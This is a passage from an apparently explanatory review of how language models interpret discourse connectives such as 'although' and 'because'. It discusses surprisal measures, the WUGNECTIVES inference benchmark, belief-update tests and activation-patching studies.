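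Surprisal may be the wrong measure for reversals. *Unpredictable But Expected* (2026) compares model surprisal with human data on words such as "fork" and "shovel" in stories about digging a hole. When the context leads readers to expect an unusual tool, "fork" should be easier for them than "shovel", but the models' surprisal didn't show this. The paper's explanation is that readers can expect something unusual without knowing what it will be. Similarly, "She failed it. Even so, she..." could continue with Liz celebrating, sleeping well or signing up for another course, so "celebrated" makes sense there but isn't very probable.

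### Objections, and what newer models do

Thirty pairs are enough to show that a model fails almost completely, but too few to measure a middling score precisely. If a model gets none of the 30 right, the exact 95% interval for its true pair accuracy runs from 0% to about 12%. For ALBERT-xxlarge, which got nine right, the interval runs from 15% to 49%. All 30 pairs come from a single experiment on cause and concession, so they give little evidence about other relations.

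The criticism that the passages are unnatural is fair for the Maggie sentences, which hardly anyone would write. It applies less to the stories about Liz, because people rated those and scored the sensible versions higher.

The failures of 2021 are poor evidence about the models of 2026, mainly because of the tested models' age. The largest model in the 2021 tests had 355 million parameters, and the English reversal grew steadily from DistilGPT-2 to GPT-Neo. There doesn't seem to be a published rerun of the 30 pairs with a current model. A rerun would need new pairs, because the originals have been online since 2021 and may be in the training data.

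Related tests of newer models give mixed results. In the 19 wikiHow revisions with one acceptable connective, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the right connective in 14 cases and the wrong one in 1. But in *WUGNECTIVES*, where models have to infer facts from a connective, every model performed at chance on concession.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest current counterpart to the Maggie test. The researchers wrote or collected 271 short texts that suggest something without stating it, each with a follow-up that cancels the suggestion. One newspaper passage says that growers have researched the Fuji apple extensively and that strains now "age as gracefully as the Granny apples". This suggests that Fujis last as long as Grannies, but the next sentence cancels the suggestion by casting doubt on the experiments.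 The models judged whether the suggested statement was true before and after the cancellation, rather than choosing connectives.

Unlike Pandia and colleagues' work, this study had people judge the same items as the models. On 31 newspaper passages with unstated causal relations, Qwen 3 32B lowered its probability for the suggested statement 94% of the time, and people did so 90% of the time. On real telephone conversations, the figures were 84% for the best model and 92% for people. When the score also required accepting the suggested statement in the first place, the best model scored 40% on the conversations and people scored 72%.

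Current models can follow a cancellation in edited prose about as well as people, but they have more trouble with real conversation. Some of their correct answers may depend little on the text, because two models judged correctly that "some" suggests "not all" in all of those items without seeing the sentence.

The scoring favours open models. Their exact probabilities are available, so even the smallest drop counts as a success. For GPT-5.4, the researchers had to estimate the probability from ten sampled answers, so a shift too small to change any of those answers was scored as no shift. This may partly explain why GPT-5.4 updated its judgement in only 32% of the conversations after a cancellation. It had the same score for follow-ups that strengthened the suggestion, where the estimate can't rise if all ten answers are already "true".

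The choice of measure can also affect how models compare with people. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) re-examines a study that found models lagging behind people on simple statements, and argues that it overestimated the people and underestimated the models. When the researchers used log probabilities, even Llama-2-70B, a model from 2023, had close to perfect accuracy. *ExpliCa* (Miliani, Auriemma and colleagues, 2025) is a better starting point for connectives. It tests causal and temporal connectives with the events in different orders, scores models both by prompting and by the probability they assign to the text, and includes people's ratings of how acceptable the items are.

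## Testing what a model infers from a connective

A researcher can also leave the connective in place and test what the model concludes from it. A reader who has never heard of either place can tell from "I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh because I hate islands" that Wugsville isn't an island. If "although" replaces "because", Wugsville must be one.

Near-synonyms cause no trouble in this kind of test because the answer is a fact about Wugsville. "Although", "though" and "even though" all lead to the same conclusion, so nobody has to decide which of them is correct. The drawback is that a model can get a yes-or-no question right half the time by guessing.

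The towns are imaginary so that the model can't rely on learned facts about real ones. If the sentence were about preferring Dubai to New York because of snowy winters, a model could answer correctly from learned facts about Dubai's climate, without relying on "because".

### How WUGNECTIVES works

*WUGNECTIVES* (2025) is a set of such questions, named after "wug", a nonsense word from a 1958 study of how children learn English. In one item, Lucy says that even though she hates leafy vegetables, she prefers feps to geks. The model then has to answer yes or no to whether feps are leafy vegetables, and the right answer is yes.

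The same reasoning applies to the two towns. In "I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh because I hate islands", the speaker's hatred of islands is the reason for the preference, so Wugsville can't be an island. In "I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh. However, I hate islands", the hatred counts against Wugsville, so Wugsville must be an island.

Replacing "hate" with "love" reverses both answers, which gives four combinations:

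| Speaker's feeling about islands | Connective | Is Wugsville an island? |
|---|---|---|
| love | because | yes |
| hate | because | no |
| love | however | no |
| hate | however | yes |

A model that ignored the connective and relied only on the words "love" and "hate" could get every "because" item right, but it would then get every "however" item wrong.

Other items test whether a model can infer a category or an order of events. "I like wugs, for example, daxes are nice" implies that daxes are a kind of wug, and "Daxday happened once Wugfest took place" implies that Wugfest started first.

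The test has 740 sentences with 41 connectives. Each sentence appears with 12 wordings of the question, which makes 8,880 items. The paper's breakdown by relation adds up to 1,140 sentences, probably because it counts the sentences about preferences twice. Halving the counts for those sentences brings the total to 740.

The researchers tested 17 open models from the Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For 16 of the models, they compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. The other, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, wrote out its own reasoning before answering.

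### Good results on cause, chance results on concession

| Relation | Typical connectives | Result (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | because, so, therefore | 13 of 17 models beat chance by at least five points on both reason and result |
| Concession | although, but, however | all 17 models at about chance |
| Example | for example, such as | most models at chance, but 82% for the reasoning model |
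| Time order | before, once, then | large differences between models |

A score of 50% on concession could mean that a model always answers yes, or that it treats "although" as "because" about half the time. The second probably explains some of the errors, because models often scored below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. A pair score, like the one for minimal pairs, would show how often a model changes its answer when "although" replaces "because".

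In the items about time, sentences with connectives such as "then" and "afterwards" nearly always mention the earlier event first. A model that always chose the event mentioned first would get 92.5% of these items right, but only 56.4% of those with connectives such as "once" and "after". A high score on items with connectives like "then" is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the connective.

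The expected answers to a few items are doubtful. For example, "Wugfest happened even though Daxday took place" is supposed to imply that Daxday started first. The best models did much worse on sentences like this than on other sentences about time, which the paper takes as further evidence that models have trouble with concession. But the sentence would also be true if both festivals began at the same time, so an answer marked wrong here is hardly a mistake.

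The preference items are more convincing, but they work only for properties a thing either has or lacks, as the paper acknowledges. "Although I love tall buildings, I prefer Austin to New York" doesn't mean that Austin has no tall buildings, only that it may have fewer. The test includes both being an island and having mountains nearby, and being an island is the clearer case. The paper reports no human scores for these items. People might not score 100% either, because they find concessive connectives harder to process than causal ones, according to brain studies the paper cites.

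#### Reasoning, size and real-world knowledge

The reasoning model had the best results overall. By the paper's estimate, it was about six percentage points more accurate than the basic version of the same Qwen model and eight points more accurate than the version trained to follow instructions. It was no better than either on concession. The other versions had to answer immediately, so the improvement could come from the training or from working through the problem before answering.

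Model size and instruction training made no consistent difference, and models did no better on connectives that are more common in a large collection of training text. But none of the 17 models had more than 14 billion parameters, and only one reasoned before answering, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

The researchers also repeated part of the test with real things, as in "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale". Scores rose, especially for larger models, which is unsurprising because a model can correctly answer that mangos are fruits without using the sentence. Scores on concession improved the least, and models with fewer than eight billion parameters did particularly badly on it. If a model normally answers that mangos are fruits, but answers that they aren't after reading "Although I hate fruits, I prefer mangos to kale", the sentence has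 caused the error.

Concessive connectives can also mislead models in more ordinary sentences. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) gives the example "Even though she had homework to do that night, Jesse helped Skylar study". A model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another treated the sentence as contradicting the claim that Jesse had homework, although it states that she did. This mistake differs from the one about fruits. "Even though" denies that Jesse was too busy to help, as a reader might expect from the homework, but it doesn't deny that she had homework.

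### Consistent answers about a relation

*Discursive Socratic Questioning* (Miao et al., 2024) tested models with questions about how the parts of a passage are related. It also checked whether a model rejected relations that didn't hold and whether its answers were consistent. For example, a model that agrees the rain was the reason the match was cancelled should also agree that the cancellation was a result of the rain, and deny that the match was cancelled despite the rain. A model that answers yes to everything would get the first two questions right but not the third.

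In its account of the study, *WUGNECTIVES* notes that models did better on these questions when the passage had an explicit connective. This suggests that models use connectives to some extent when they interpret a passage. But a model may have already learned that rain stops matches, so a right answer about a familiar event doesn't show how much it relied on the connective. Questions about imaginary towns and vegetables are therefore a stricter test.

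### Surprisal after a connective

Researchers can also test what a model infers without asking it questions, by measuring how a connective changes the probability the model assigns to the words that follow. The measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the text before it. With base-2 logarithms, a word with a probability of 1/4 has a surprisal of 2, and a word with a probability of 1/32 has a surprisal of 5.

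Cong and colleagues found that "even so" reversed GPT-Neo's predictions in the stories about Liz's exam. Comparing the model with people helps show how strong the effect was. In the original experiment by Xiang and Kuperberg, 40 people completed the stories. The table shows how often they produced the verb that the researchers later tested, such as "celebrated", averaged over all the stories.

| Exam | Connective | People who produced the verb |
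|---|---|---|
| aced | none | 42% |
| failed | none | 3% |
| failed | even so | 31% |
| aced | even so | 4% |

Without a connective, people were 14 times as likely to produce the verb in stories where it made sense as in stories where it didn't. With "even so", they were about eight times as likely. Cong and colleagues don't specify which logarithm they used, but if it was the natural logarithm, GPT-Neo's average surprisals correspond to ratios of about 8.5 without a connective and only 1.7 with "even so". These comparisons are rough because averaging logarithms is different from averaging percentages, but "even so" clearly changed people's expectations much more than the model's.

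In these stories, 31% of people's answers matched the tested verb, so the verb was somewhat predictable. This also partly answers the objection that a word can make sense after "even so" and still be too hard to predict.

Cong and colleagues then tried six more connectives in GPT-Neo, both at the start of a new sentence and after a comma. With "nevertheless", "nonetheless", "but" and "yet", the fitting endings had lower surprisal in both positions. "Regardless" didn't show this pattern in either position, and "still" showed it only at the start of a sentence. Both words have other uses, as in "regardless of the weather" and "she was still asleep", which may weaken their effect. There were no human data for any of the six.

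### Changing the model's internal activity

A change in surprisal shows that a connective affects a model's predictions, but not where in the model this happens. *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) investigates this by changing the model's internal activity while it processes a sentence. Such interventions give stronger evidence than a probe, because a probe can find information that the model never uses.

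They had LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B choose between "able" and "unable" in sentences such as these:

- John studied hard, so he was ___ to pass the exam. (able)
- John studied hard, yet he was ___ to pass the exam. (unable)

They also wrote sentences with the answers reversed, such as "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team", where "unable" fits. A model that had only learned to put "able" after "so" would get this wrong. With no solved examples in the prompt, LLaMA scored an F1 of 0.96 and Mistral 0.80.

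In activation patching, the researchers run the model on the "so" sentence and save its internal vectors. They then run it on the "yet" sentence, but replace the vector at one layer and one word with the one saved from the "so" sentence. If the answer changes from "unable" to "able", the replaced vector carried information the model used to produce its answer.

They measured the size of the change from the difference between the model's scores for "able" and "unable":

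effect = (patched − original) / (other sentence − original)

Suppose the difference is −4 for the "yet" sentence, +4 for the "so" sentence and +2 for the "yet" sentence after patching. The effect is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75, so replacing one vector moved the difference three-quarters of the way to its value for the "so" sentence.

LLaMA has 32 layers. Replacing the vector at "so" or "yet" in the early and middle layers changed the answer, but replacing it in later layers had little effect. At the last word of the prompt, replacing the vector had little effect in the early layers and flipped the answer at around layer 15. The model therefore seems to process the connective early, combine it with the rest of the sentence by about the middle layers, and then mostly carry the result forward.

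Some layers favored one answer regardless of the sentence. The attention outputs of layers 2, 3, 8, 10 and 12 tended to push LLaMA toward "unable", while those of layers 6, 7, 15 and 22 pushed it toward "able". So a model can have a built-in preference for one answer and still usually answer correctly, because other layers compensate.

LLaMA's high score is surprising because the slightly newer Llama 3.1 models of the same size were at chance on concession in *WUGNECTIVES*. The results may differ because LLaMA was tested on familiar facts, such as that studying helps people pass exams, so after "yet" it only had to reverse an expectation. In the Wugsville examples, the model has to use the connective and the speaker's feelings to infer a fact it couldn't have learned in training. If this explanation is right, these models can recognize that "yet" and "although" signal something unexpected,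 but have trouble using that signal to infer something new. The tests also differ in their prompts and sentence patterns, so the explanation needs a direct test.

#### A wider range of relations

Bhattacharyya and Wein studied only two relations, with a test set of 30 examples. *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) covered 13 relations from the PDTB, using an older model, GPT-2 medium. After "Bob is hungry, so", the model had to choose "he goes to the canteen", and after "Bob is hungry, but", it had to choose "the canteen is closed".

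Copying the activity of the roughly 200 connections that mattered most for this choice, or 0.2% of the total, from the "so" run into the "but" run restored about 90% of GPT-2's original preference for the "so" ending. Copying the activity of the same number of randomly chosen connections had almost no effect. Any two relations shared about 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections, so GPT-2 doesn't seem to have a separate mechanism for each relation.

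Miao and Kan first trained GPT-2 on examples of the task, and even then it was right only about 80% of the time. Some of their results may come from that training rather than from what GPT-2 had learned from ordinary text. Bhattacharyya and Wein avoided this problem by using the models as released.

### Choosing a connective and interpreting one

A model could score well at filling in missing connectives but still be bad at interpreting them. It might have learned that "although" often appears in sentences about hard-working students who fail, yet be unable to infer anything from the word in a sentence about an unfamiliar town. Such a model could write fluently but misread text written by other people. Given a report that begins "Although the trial met its target, the company abandoned the drug", it might conclude that the trial failed, much as the other model answered that Jesse did not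 have homework.

A gap-filling test can also underestimate how well a model understands connectives. A model that understands "although" might still lose points because it overuses "and", picks a near-synonym or lacks a fact about the world.

Existing results suggest that choosing a connective is easier than interpreting one, at least in familiar contexts. GPT-2 usually preferred the right connective in the wikiHow revisions where only one was acceptable, while much newer models performed at chance when they had to interpret concession in *WUGNECTIVES*. But the two tests used different passages and relations, and familiar subjects may have made the wikiHow items easier.

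A fairer comparison would test both skills on the same sentences. In the table of four combinations, any two columns determine the third. To test interpretation, a researcher can give the model the speaker's feeling and the connective, then ask whether Wugsville is an island. To test choice, the researcher can state that Wugsville is an island and ask the model to choose between "because" and "although" in "I prefer Wugsville to Daxburgh ___ I hate islands". Both versions have two possible answers, and world knowledge doesn't help with either. If a model did well on the choice but stayed at chance on the question about Wugsville, the problem would have to be in drawing the inference, since it would already have shown that it can tell the two connectives apart.
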